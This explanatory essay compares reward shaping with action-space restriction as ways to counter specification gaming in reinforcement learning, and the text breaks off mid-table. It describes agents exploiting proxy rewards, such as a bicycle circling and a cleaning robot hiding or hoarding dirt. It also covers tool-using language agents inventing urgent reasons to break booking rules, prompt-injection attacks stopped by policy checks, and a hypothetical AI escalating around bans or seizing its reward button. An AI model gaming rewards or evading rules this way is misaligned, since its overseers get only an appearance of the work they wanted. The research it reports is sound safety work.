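# Shaped rewards and restricted action spaces: two ways a designer's knowledge biases a learning agent

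## Two places to put what a designer knows: the reward and the permitted actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score, called the reward. The agent's environment is everything it acts on. Researchers have used the method on board games, robots and, in recent years, language models.

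Trial and error is slow, and the designer usually knows something useful before training begins, such as that a walking robot should stay upright or that a driver should head for the destination. The designer can put this knowledge into the reward by giving extra points for behaviour that looks like progress, which is called reward shaping. The designer can also put it into the set of actions the agent can take, usually by removing actions that seem useless or harmful. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named this action space shaping by analogy with reward shaping. They also use the term for merging several actions into one and for cutting a continuous control into a few fixed steps.

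Adding rewards can change which behaviour is best for the agent, while removing actions limits what it can do at all. The difference matters because agents often find a way to collect reward without doing the job the designer intended, and the designer then has to decide whether to change the reward or the permitted actions.

### Training as a search

At each step in reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks one action from a set. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. In the video game Pong, the state might be the positions of the ball and the paddles, the actions are up, down and stay, and the reward might be a point whenever the opponent misses. A policy is a rule that determines which action, or which mix of actions, the agent takes in each state.

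To compare policies, a designer needs one number for each. The usual choice is the expected discounted return, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, writes in this form:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward at the first step, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.95, a point received twenty steps from now is worth about 0.36 of a point now. At γ = 1, there is no discount.

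The agent's permitted set, P, is the set of policies it can carry out. Training is a search for the policy in P with the highest J. The list of actions mostly determines P, but a motor's top speed or a locked door in a simulated building also removes policies from it. Learning algorithms don't check every policy in P. They start with one policy, try actions, estimate the returns that follow, and shift towards the actions with better estimates, so the starting policy can also affect the result.

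A designer can therefore alter J, P or the starting point of the search.

A bonus for progress changes J. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for leaving a maze, and the designer adds 0.1 for every step that brings it closer to the exit. The robot can still do everything it could do before, but the policies' total rewards have changed, and their ranking may have changed too.

Removing a button changes P. Kanervisto and colleagues report that in contests to train agents to play Minecraft, entrants often delete the "sneak" action, because it isn't crucial to progress, and the "backward" action, because a beginner agent with both "forward" and "backward" spends its time jittering on the spot. They add that deleting actions takes knowledge of the game and may limit what the agent can do. Robot engineers can get a similar effect less obviously by writing a walking controller by hand and letting the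 learner add only small corrections. If the controller orders a knee to 30 degrees and the learned correction can't exceed 2 degrees, the knee will go somewhere between 28 and 32, whatever the reward. The robot's list of actions is unchanged, but P no longer includes most of the ways it could have moved.

A sensible initial policy changes where learning starts. In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal (1997) observes that people rarely learn a task from scratch, and examines how priming a learner with demonstrations affects the reinforcement learning that follows. Among other things, he primes the learner's Q-function, its running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. Priming doesn't change which policy is best in P, but it can determine whether the learner reaches that policy in a training run of limited length.

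### True reward, proxy reward and loopholes

The true reward is a score that measures exactly what the designer wants. Designers rarely have one, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, such as a sensor reading, a test result or a hurried rating from a person. The two rewards can score most behaviour similarly and still rank different behaviour highest.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives about the smallest example in which this goes badly. Its world has three states, and the agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state with zero reward. From there, "move" leads with a small probability ε to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. Another "move" leads to a goal with a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The paper scores a policy by its average reward per step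 rather than its discounted return, which simplifies the arithmetic. If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves takes 102 steps on average to complete a cycle and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. No policy does better on the true reward.

Now suppose the designer, who knows that the stepping stone leads to the goal, gives it +1 in the proxy. Going round earns 21 points in 102 steps, about 0.21 a step, while an agent that reaches the stepping stone and stays there earns 1 point at every step. Staying is now the best policy under the proxy, but on the true reward it scores −1 a step, the worst possible in this world. The designer was right about where the stepping stone leads, but mistakenly rewarded it as if it were a goal in itself.

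Marklund and colleagues also draw the problem as geometry, which helps in understanding J and P in general. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The permitted policies fill a region, here a flat triangle. The reward is a direction, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. Tilting the direction a little, as happens when the stepping stone gains its point, can make a different corner the farthest. Deleting "stay" at the stepping stone would cut that corner off the region without changing the direction.

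A loophole is a permitted behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward, such as staying on the stepping stone. A designer can counter a loophole by lowering its proxy score or by removing the behaviour from the permitted set P.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known experimental case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*).

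*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998), an article in a Danish physics magazine, describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle. The agent received the lean of the bicycle, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. Its only reward signal was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. The longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average over forty agents, it took about 500 falls to learn to stay up for 1,000 seconds, at which point Randløv stopped the training.

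Steering to a distant goal is harder to learn from a rare signal, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In a passage quoted in Klassen's slides, Randløv and Alstrøm note that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. If the bicycle rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap brings it 60 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points once. The circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap and keeps earning points.

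Klassen shows the same effect in a toy example simple enough to compare the policies exactly in one line. Four positions lie in a row with the goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, except the last, which reaches the goal and earns 100. With these rewards, the best policy is to head straight for the goal. If the designer adds 3 points to every move toward the goal, a forward move that stops short of it earns 2 points, while a move back still loses 1. An agent that shuttles forward and back then earns 1 point every two moves, and without a discount or a time limit its total grows without bound.

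The discount matters more here than it does in the usual account. From the far end of the row, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 points at γ = 0.99 and shuttling endlessly about 51, so going to the goal is better. At γ = 0.999, the goal is worth about 106 and shuttling about 501, so the same 3-point bonus makes it better to shuttle forever than to finish the task.

The circling bicycle scored well on the reward it trained on, whereas an agent that fails to learn scores poorly, and more training or a better algorithm should help it. Because of the bonus, reaching the goal was no longer the best policy, so a stronger learner would have moved further from what Randløv and Alstrøm wanted. Circling around the starting point was probably not the best response to the bonus, though. If arrival ends the ride and adds little reward, a bicycle could collect more by riding nearly all the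 way to the goal and circling there. So the agent's learning was probably imperfect too, but perfecting it would not have brought the bicycle to the goal.

Researchers still train bicycles with rewards of this kind. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a reward with up to 6 points for being near the goal, up to 1.5 for heading towards it, and a flat 10 for staying upright, along with penalties for rolling sideways, going too fast and turning sharply. The heading term is a cosine, which turns negative when the bicycle rides away, so one lap of a circle far from the goal earns roughly nothing from it. The 1998 bonus had no such penalty for riding away. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known bugs of this sort to bonuses that lack the form now known as potential-based, which leaves the best policy unchanged.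 *CycleRL* (2026) describes another bicycle controller, which earns its reward for staying up and for matching a commanded speed and heading, and the paper still lists reward shaping among the method's important engineering decisions.

### A cleaning robot that covers dirt

The bicycle example shows how a bonus can affect J. To compare changing J with changing P, it helps to have a task with an obvious loophole where both are easy to change. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, preprint, October 2026) provides one.

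A robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid that contains four units of dirt and one disposal bin. It has six actions: move in any of four directions, vacuum, and cover. Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, if the robot is on the bin, empties what it is carrying. The robot can carry only one unit. Covering lays a rug over the dirt in the robot's cell. An episode lasts 40 steps.

The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean, including any where a rug covers the dirt. The count excludes the bin's cell, so it can reach at most 24 of the 25 cells, and it starts at 20 because four cells are dirty. Osei rewarded the learner for changes in this count, so covering a unit of dirt earns 1 point, the same as vacuuming it up. Emptying the robot into the bin earns nothing further.

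The robot therefore has two loopholes. It can cover dirt, or it can pick up a unit and never deliver it. Deleting the "cover" action would close the first. The carrying limit keeps the second small, because the robot can hold at most one undelivered unit when the episode ends.

Before any training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered every unit of dirt it came to, and the other carried every unit to the bin. They ended with nearly the same sensor count, 24.0 for the covering policy and 23.9 for the carrying policy, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6 respectively.

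Covering dirt with the rug earns more than taking it to the bin because it is faster. Suppose the robot is standing on one unit of dirt, a second unit lies two cells away, and the bin is four cells from both. A robot that covers the first unit can cover the second three steps later. A robot that vacuums up the first unit has to take it to the bin before it can return for the second, so it earns its second point ten steps after its first. Discounted from the first point at Osei's factor of 0.95, the covering route is worth 1.86 points and the delivery route 1.60. Random exploration will also find covering early because it takes a single action, whereas a delivery takes a whole sequence in the right order.

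Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the Q-function, for 500 episodes on the proxy. She added potential-based shaping terms to guide the robot towards dirt and towards the bin. She never trained it on the true reward. In a test run of the finished policy, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. The sensor count rose by 2 and the true reward was 0. The true reward had also stayed near 0 throughout training.

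Osei describes the proxy score as near the maximum, which slightly overstates the agent's performance, because most of that score comes from cells that were clean when the episode began. The agent found the loophole but used it on only half the dirt, earning 2 of the 4 available points. The preprint also gives the final sensor count as 23, which would be a gain of 3 from the starting count of 20. That doesn't match the gain of 2 that Osei reports for the same run, though the true reward is 0 with either figure.

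The evidence is limited in other ways. Osei trained on a single layout, with the dirt, the bin and the robot's starting cell always in the same places, and she makes no claim about other layouts. She also deliberately designed the world so that the sensor's readings could differ from the true state. The gridworld is a useful illustration because anyone can list its loopholes by hand and check what happens to each when a rule changes, but it can't show how often learners find loopholes in tasks that people care about.

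## The case for restriction: remove the option instead of pricing it

A designer who sees the cleaning robot laying rugs over dirt can penalize it for each rug or remove the "cover" action. A penalty leaves covering available, and it works only if the designer picks a suitable amount and the learner responds as hoped. Removing the action doesn't depend on either condition, and it leaves the rewards for all other behaviour unchanged. In favourable cases, it also lets the designer guarantee something about the agent before training.

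### What deletion leaves in place

Suppose the robot has only three policies. Covering all the dirt scores 4 on the proxy. Delivering scores 3, because the robot runs out of time for the last unit. Waiting scores 0.

Suppose also that the designer can't detect rugs directly, so a second sensor triggers the penalty. It raises an alarm when a cell stops looking dirty and the bin doesn't open within ten steps. All four rugs set it off, but so do two of the three deliveries, because the bin is too far away to reach in ten steps.

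| Policy | Proxy score | "Cover" deleted | Fine of 0.4 per alarm | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 4 | unavailable | 2.4 | 0 | −4 |
| Deliver | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fine of 0.4, covering is still the best policy. A fine of 1 works. A fine of 2 stops the covering but also makes delivery worse than doing nothing, so the best policy is to wait. The designer has to choose a fine between 0.5 and 1.5 without knowing those limits. If the designer deletes the option to cover instead, delivery still beats waiting by 3 points, as it did before.

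Deleting an action removes every policy that ever uses it, possibly including some good ones. The remaining policies always keep their expected returns, and therefore their order, because a policy's expected return depends only on the reward, the environment and what that policy does.

An added reward term can reverse the ranking of any two policies that behave differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write a policy's return as a sum over all states and actions of the reward for each, multiplied by the policy's discounted number of visits to it. Suppose two policies have different visits, and the designer adds a bonus to each state and action equal to k times the lower-ranked policy's visits minus the higher-ranked policy's. The lower-ranked policy's return then rises, relative to the other's, by k times the sum of the squared differences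 in visits. Because that sum is positive, a large enough k reverses the ranking. Potential-based shaping belongs to a special class of terms that never reverse a ranking, but a bonus chosen by instinct usually falls outside that class.

Deleting an option leaves the proxy's ranking of the others unchanged, though, and that ranking may differ from the true one. In the table, deletion helps because delivery happens to rank just below covering. If another loophole had ranked there, deletion would have moved it to the top instead.

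### A bound that holds for any learner

For her gridworld, Osei proves an identity that shows how much a restriction can promise. She defines a cost that rises by 1 each time the robot covers a unit of dirt, and by 1 more if the robot is still carrying a unit when the episode ends. Then, for any policy and any episode,

proxy gain = true reward + cost

where the proxy gain is the rise in the sensor count over the episode.

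The proof tracks each unit of dirt to the end of the episode. A unit that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the proxy gain, 1 to the cost and nothing to the true reward. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy gain when the robot picks it up, 1 to the true reward when it reaches the bin, and nothing to the cost. In each case, both sides of the equation rise by the same amount. Osei's sketch omits units that the robot never touches, which add 0 to everything.

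The proof depends on the robot carrying at most one unit. If it could end the episode holding two, its proxy gain would be 2, its true reward 0 and its cost only 1, and the identity would fail. Osei warns against assuming that the identity holds in worlds where behaviour doesn't divide so cleanly.

Now suppose the designer applies an action mask, a rule that makes chosen actions unavailable in chosen states, and masks "cover" everywhere. No unit can add to the cost by being covered, and at most one can add to it by being left in the robot. The cost is therefore 0 or 1, and

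true reward ≥ proxy gain − 1.

Osei states a more general version, in which capping the cost at K keeps the true reward within K of the proxy gain. She suggests enforcing the cap by masking actions or ending the episode once the robot reaches it. Removing the "cover" action from the start gives K = 1.

If the sensor count rises by 4, at least three units are in the bin. This holds for a perfect learner, a half-trained one and a robot that acts at random. The mask also gives the robot a reason to deliver, because it has to deliver the unit it holds before it can pick up another and earn the next point. However, the bound doesn't make the robot work, since a robot that sits still has a proxy gain of 0 and satisfies it.

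Osei leaves the masked variant to future work. She tested a fine instead, deducting 2 points of training reward for each point of cost, so covering a unit earned 1 point and lost 2. She trained this agent for 300 more episodes than the one without a fine, and drew half of each training batch from recorded episodes of a policy that always delivers. In the final test, the proxy gain was 3, the true reward 2 and the cost 1. Osei describes the final policy as free of both concealment and abandonment. The agent did cover nothing, but by her accounting the point of cost must then be a unit it was still carrying at the end.

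With a proxy gain of 3, the masked bound guarantees a true reward of at least 2, which is what the fined agent got in this one run. But the fined agent's result depended on details of the training. In an earlier version, Osei kept the recorded episodes in the same memory as the agent's own experience, which gradually overwrote them, and the true reward fell back towards that of the agent with no fine. A mistake like that could make a masked robot idle or clumsy, but it couldn't make the sensor count overstate the deliveries by more than one. Whether a masked robot would learn to deliver much is untested.

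### Limiting policies as a general remedy

Skalse and colleagues base their case for limiting policies on a general definition rather than a single gridworld. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Whether this happens depends on which policies are allowed, so the same two rewards can be hackable over one set of policies but not over a smaller one.

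Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0 points). The owner's ranking is the reverse, since the attic is worth 1 point and the other two rooms are worth 2, so the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair.

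Now suppose the robot's charging dock is in the attic and it can't leave until the attic is clean. Every policy that cleans anything now cleans the attic, and the proxy scores them all at 1. The proxy no longer ranks any worse policy above a better one, even though the reward hasn't changed. But cleaning one room scores the same as cleaning three, so the owner may still get only a clean attic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, only trivial or equivalent pairs of reward functions are unhackable. They conclude that in practice people must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the optimisation, or else give up optimising rewards altogether. But their definition counts a pair as hackable if even one change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, however unlikely a learner is to make that change, and they note that a hackable reward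 is far from certain to be hacked. The paper therefore supports restriction as a remedy that can work in principle, but doesn't show that a designer always needs it.

### Shields: working out which actions to remove

"Cover" is easy to delete because the robot never needs it, but most risky actions are risky only in some states, and sometimes only because of what happens several steps later. Shielding is a way to work out which actions to block in each state. It comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, with a hot-water tank as one example.

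The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre a second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres a second while a valve is open. The agent opens and closes the valve, and tries to learn the most energy-efficient way to do so. The designer knows in advance that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds to limit wear.

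The designer writes these rules, called the specification, in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The rules may only require that certain bad things never happen. Software turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that tracks whether the rules still hold.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of how the environment can behave. For the tank, it consists of the ranges of inflow and outflow above. It doesn't need to include energy use, which the agent will learn about.

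The software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system. The environment picks any behaviour the abstraction allows, the system picks an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The game for the tank has 602 states. Solving it gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system can follow the rules forever, whatever the environment does.

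In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region. It can act as an action mask, giving the agent the list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe.

In the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, so from 93 the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level is at least 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. Both limits follow from looking ahead and are not written in the designer's rules.

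Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, however badly it learns, and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield blocks only actions that a designer with the same information couldn't safely permit. For any blocked action, there is an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

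The guarantee depends on the abstraction covering everything the real environment can do. If a fault lets water in at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could take the tank to 102. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the game counts any observation outside the abstraction as a win for the system. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and argue that this is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state.

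The shielding experiments include one comparison between blocking unsafe actions and penalizing them. A robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A learner with a shield reached the maximum reward, as did one with neither a shield nor large penalties, but an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. Only the unshielded learners ever had negative total rewards. The abstraction of the grid was exact, which favours the shield, and a more carefully chosen penalty might have done better. In a separate driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed.

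Recent work applies the same idea to language models that act by calling tools, such as a flight-booking service. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a company travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when no economy seat is left. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. The system turns the manual into temporal logic, solves a game much like the one for the tank, and checks each call before it goes through.

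Anand and colleagues found that blocking alone could leave an agent repeating the same forbidden call, so their shield also suggests a permitted next step. Their guarantee is weaker than the tank's because it relies on language models to convert the manual into formulas, and on another to interpret the task and some of the tools' replies while the agent works. The conversion process tests the formulas against example cases, but Anand and colleagues say that passing doesn't prove the formulas capture every requirement.

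*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a similar check with the policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five Qwen models of different sizes worked through τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without the check, they made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it, they made none. On another benchmark, DTap, the check cut the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allows.

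### Weak pay and a short list of permitted activities

Economists have studied a similar choice in the workplace, where an employer can pay for results or limit what employees may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider jobs with several parts, some of them hard to measure. They give the example of teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if they are paid by test scores.

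They prove that a flat fee is the best contract for a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care and courtesy can't, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In their model, the job is worthless without care, and the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes the contractor attend only to punctuality, so the job becomes worthless. Without a bonus, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will divide them as the homeowner asks.

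Flat or weak pay also makes private business during working hours more attractive, because work brings the employee little extra money. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an employer can ban a private activity outright more easily than monitor how much of it goes on. A ban on personal phone calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the working day.

In their model, the employee earns a commission α on measured work and spends time on each permitted private activity until another hour of it is worth only α. The commission also fixes the total time the employee spends on everything, so every private hour comes out of the employer's time. With a lower commission, the employee spends more time on private activities, and at some point the employer loses more from them than the employee gains, so it is better to ban them.

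The commission is low when work is hard to measure, because a noisy measure makes the employee's income uncertain and the employee dislikes risk. The best rate is

α = p / (1 + rσ²/s)

where p is the value of an hour's work to the employer, r is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and s is how many more hours of work each extra unit of commission brings.

An example with invented figures shows how the two tools fit together. An hour of work is worth $10. The employee will spend six hours a day for a flat salary and finds each hour beyond that more unpleasant than the last. Private errands are worth $15 an hour at first and less the longer they go on. The employee spends 1.4 hours on errands at a commission of $8 an hour, and 2.6 hours at a commission of $2. The table gives the combined daily value to employer and employee, minus the costs of effort and risk.

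| Commission | Errands | Work easy to measure | Work hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | allowed | $68.50 | $55.70 |
| $8 | banned | $66.40 | $53.60 |
| $2 | allowed | $59.50 | $58.70 |
| $2 | banned | $63.40 | $62.60 |

A strong commission and freedom to run errands work best when work is easy to measure. When it is hard to measure, a weak commission with a ban on errands is best, and a strong commission is worse with or without the ban. The ban partly replaces the commission as an incentive, because it reduces what the employee gives up by working, but the value of the errands is lost. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best set of bans can exclude a more valuable private activity and permit a less valuable one, if the more valuable one tempts the employee to spend too long on it.

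As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. An employer can stop its own staff from selling rivals' products. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer a second explanation, in which the firm rather than the salesperson owns the customers' goodwill, so the pattern alone doesn't show that bans explain the choice.

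The flat wage does not carry over to a learning agent. It works for people because they will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and follow instructions while they do it. An agent that learns from scratch has no such willingness, and it learns nothing from a constant reward. Bans carry over better. Covering dirt is the robot's equivalent of an errand, and removing that action removes what the robot gives up by going to the bin.

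Language models trained on human text resemble the employee more closely, since they can do useful work before any reinforcement learning. Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities of its work, guided partly by the designer's real priorities and partly by an evaluator that measures only some of those qualities. They prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluator doesn't measure.

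They also assume that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that each pair of tools that work together adds at least one more. If every pair interacts, 5 tools bring at least 15 qualities and 20 tools at least 210. Unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang present this as a warning about agents with many tools, but it is also a reason to remove tools, since an evaluator has a better chance of covering 15 qualities than 210. The strength of that reason depends on how many pairs of tools interact, which they assume rather than measure.

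## The case that restriction only moves the exploit

Banning one behaviour does not change the agent's reward. When the cleaning robot loses its "cover" action, training still selects for whatever raises the sensor count fastest, and the next behaviour it finds may be no better than covering dirt with the rug.

Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the problem in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Suppose an agent's objective ranks one behaviour highest, and the designer forbids or penalises it. The agent may then choose the most similar behaviour that the new rule doesn't cover.

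His example is an AI system whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it can consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalize the other prohibited drugs, and it plans research into a new one. They widen the rule to cover any psychoactive drug the system forces on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit, it finds that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which no rule mentions.

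Each patch in the story addresses the options the system has at the time. The later failures come mostly from options the system gains as it becomes more capable, so good behaviour right after a patch is weak evidence that the next version will behave well.

Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions. First, the agent must be searching for behaviour that meets some criterion, so that when one behaviour is blocked, it looks for another that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for the designer to list every behaviour similar to the blocked one. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square works the same way, but nobody can check every way of drugging people. Third, the designer must be unable to state exactly what is valuable. Chess is complicated, but its rules define a win, so a chess program doesn't need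 an endless series of patches about which positions are good.

The cleaning gridworld doesn't meet the richness condition, because anyone can list its loopholes. For richer domains, Yudkowsky offers an argument and an analogy rather than an experiment. His analogy is that when a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a nearly identical one that is still legal, though he grants that people are a poor model of an algorithm. Rogero (2026) provides more recent supporting evidence in a MIRI report, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, which concludes that AI agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating.

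Yudkowsky still supports restriction, but he wants AI systems to work within a set of approved strategies rather than among all conceivable strategies minus a list of banned ones. The shield on the hot-water tank is closer to the kind of restriction he favours, since it permits only actions that are certain to keep the tank within its rules. He distrusts restrictions like deleting "cover" because a robot misused it.

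Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that maximizing an objective with ad hoc penalties looks doomed. But he thought any system with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too, so designers should avoid building systems that maximize an explicitly written objective. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement might be about whether advanced agents will search a rich set of options for the highest score. He expected them to, and thought even the "approval agents" Christiano favoured would do so once someone specified the design in more detail.

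### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why behaviours close to a banned one are likely to score well. The agent was already attempting the banned behaviour, so that behaviour probably scored highly, and other high-scoring behaviours are probably close to it.

He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase. The designer adds a rule against breaking white vases, and on the next run the robot breaks a blue one. The designer then adds a rule about blue vases, then one about red vases, and so on for other colors.

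Armstrong suggests treating the rules as examples. The robot would infer what general behaviour they are meant to prevent, and conclude that it shouldn't break vases. Some generalization is necessary anyway, because even a rule about white vases has to hold in every room and every kind of light. Inferring from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey a drunk person" that it shouldn't imprison small children would be a harder test. Armstrong leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for this, and whether the system might instead learn to manipulate the people who supply them.

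One reader was optimistic, because neural networks tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest rule isn't always the one the designer wants. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards is that they come from the button, and an agent that learns this has a reason to seize the button. A third thought the example unrealistic, since engineers who know a system well usually write patches that are at least partly general. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, though he didn't specify in that comment which parts he had changed his mind about.

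A list of bans leaves loopholes where the designer forgot a case. If the system instead learned a rule from the patches, the remaining loopholes would be cases where it generalized differently from the designer. These may be harder to find because nobody wrote them down.

### A robot with room for four units

With one change to its rules, the gridworld can show an exploit moving. Deleting "cover" kept the true reward within 1 of the proxy gain only because the robot can hold a single unit of dirt. The following is a calculation from Osei's rules, not an experiment she ran.

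Suppose the designer removes the "cover" action but the robot can carry four units of dirt. Because the proxy rewards picking dirt up and not delivering it, the robot can collect all four units and stop, ending the episode with the highest possible proxy gain and an empty bin.

| Units the robot can carry | Units certain to be in the bin if the sensor count rises by 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
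| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

The new loophole is also as quick as the old one. If the robot stands on one unit and another lies two cells away, it can pick up the second unit three steps after the first, the same step at which the old loophole would have let it cover that unit.

However, a robot that hoards the dirt scores no higher on the proxy than one that collects all four units and then carries them to the bin. Both earn 4 points at the same moments, so small details of training would determine which policy the robot learns. Delivering dirt while some remains on the floor scores lower, because the detour to the bin delays the next point.

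The robot's action mask is the same in the first and last rows of the table, but its guarantee falls from three units to none because of a storage limit that isn't part of the mask. A designer who fitted a bigger container to save trips would remove the guarantee without changing the mask.

### A ban that lowers the true reward

Restriction can also leave the designer worse off than no restriction. Suppose that a household robot has three plans, with these invented scores:

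| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| X: clean at full speed and break a vase | 10 | 8 |
| Y: push the dirt under the sofa | 9 | 1 |
| Z: clean slowly and carefully | 5 | 5 |

The robot chooses X, and the owner gets 8. The designer sees the broken vase and bans full speed. The robot now chooses Y, and the owner gets 1. If the designer discovers the dirt and bans Y as well, the robot chooses Z and the owner gets 5, which is 3 less than before either ban.

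X was a good plan with a visible fault rather than a loophole, and the robot avoided Y only because X had a higher proxy score. In general, banning the plan with the highest proxy score lowers the true reward whenever the plan with the next-highest proxy score has a lower true reward. The designer can check the plan the robot has been carrying out, but the effect of banning it depends on the plan the robot would switch to, which the designer may never have seen.

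Banning Y but not X would have had no downside. It would also have protected the owner if X had later become unavailable for another reason, such as a weak battery.

### When can two rewards never disagree?

A designer would like to know that no such reversal exists before training starts. Skalse and colleagues study when this is possible. Two rewards, with returns J₁ and J₂, are a hackable pair over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

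J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable over that set. Plans Y and Z make the robot's two rewards hackable, because switching from Z to Y raises the proxy from 5 to 9 and lowers the true reward from 5 to 1. They were already hackable before the ban on X, when the robot was behaving well.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use. In the first, the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, so the designer has in effect written down the true reward. In the second, one reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, so it provides no guidance.

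The policies determine whether anything lies between these extremes. Skalse and colleagues vary how much the owner of their room-cleaning robot values each room and how much proxy reward the robot gets for cleaning it.

| Owner's value (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
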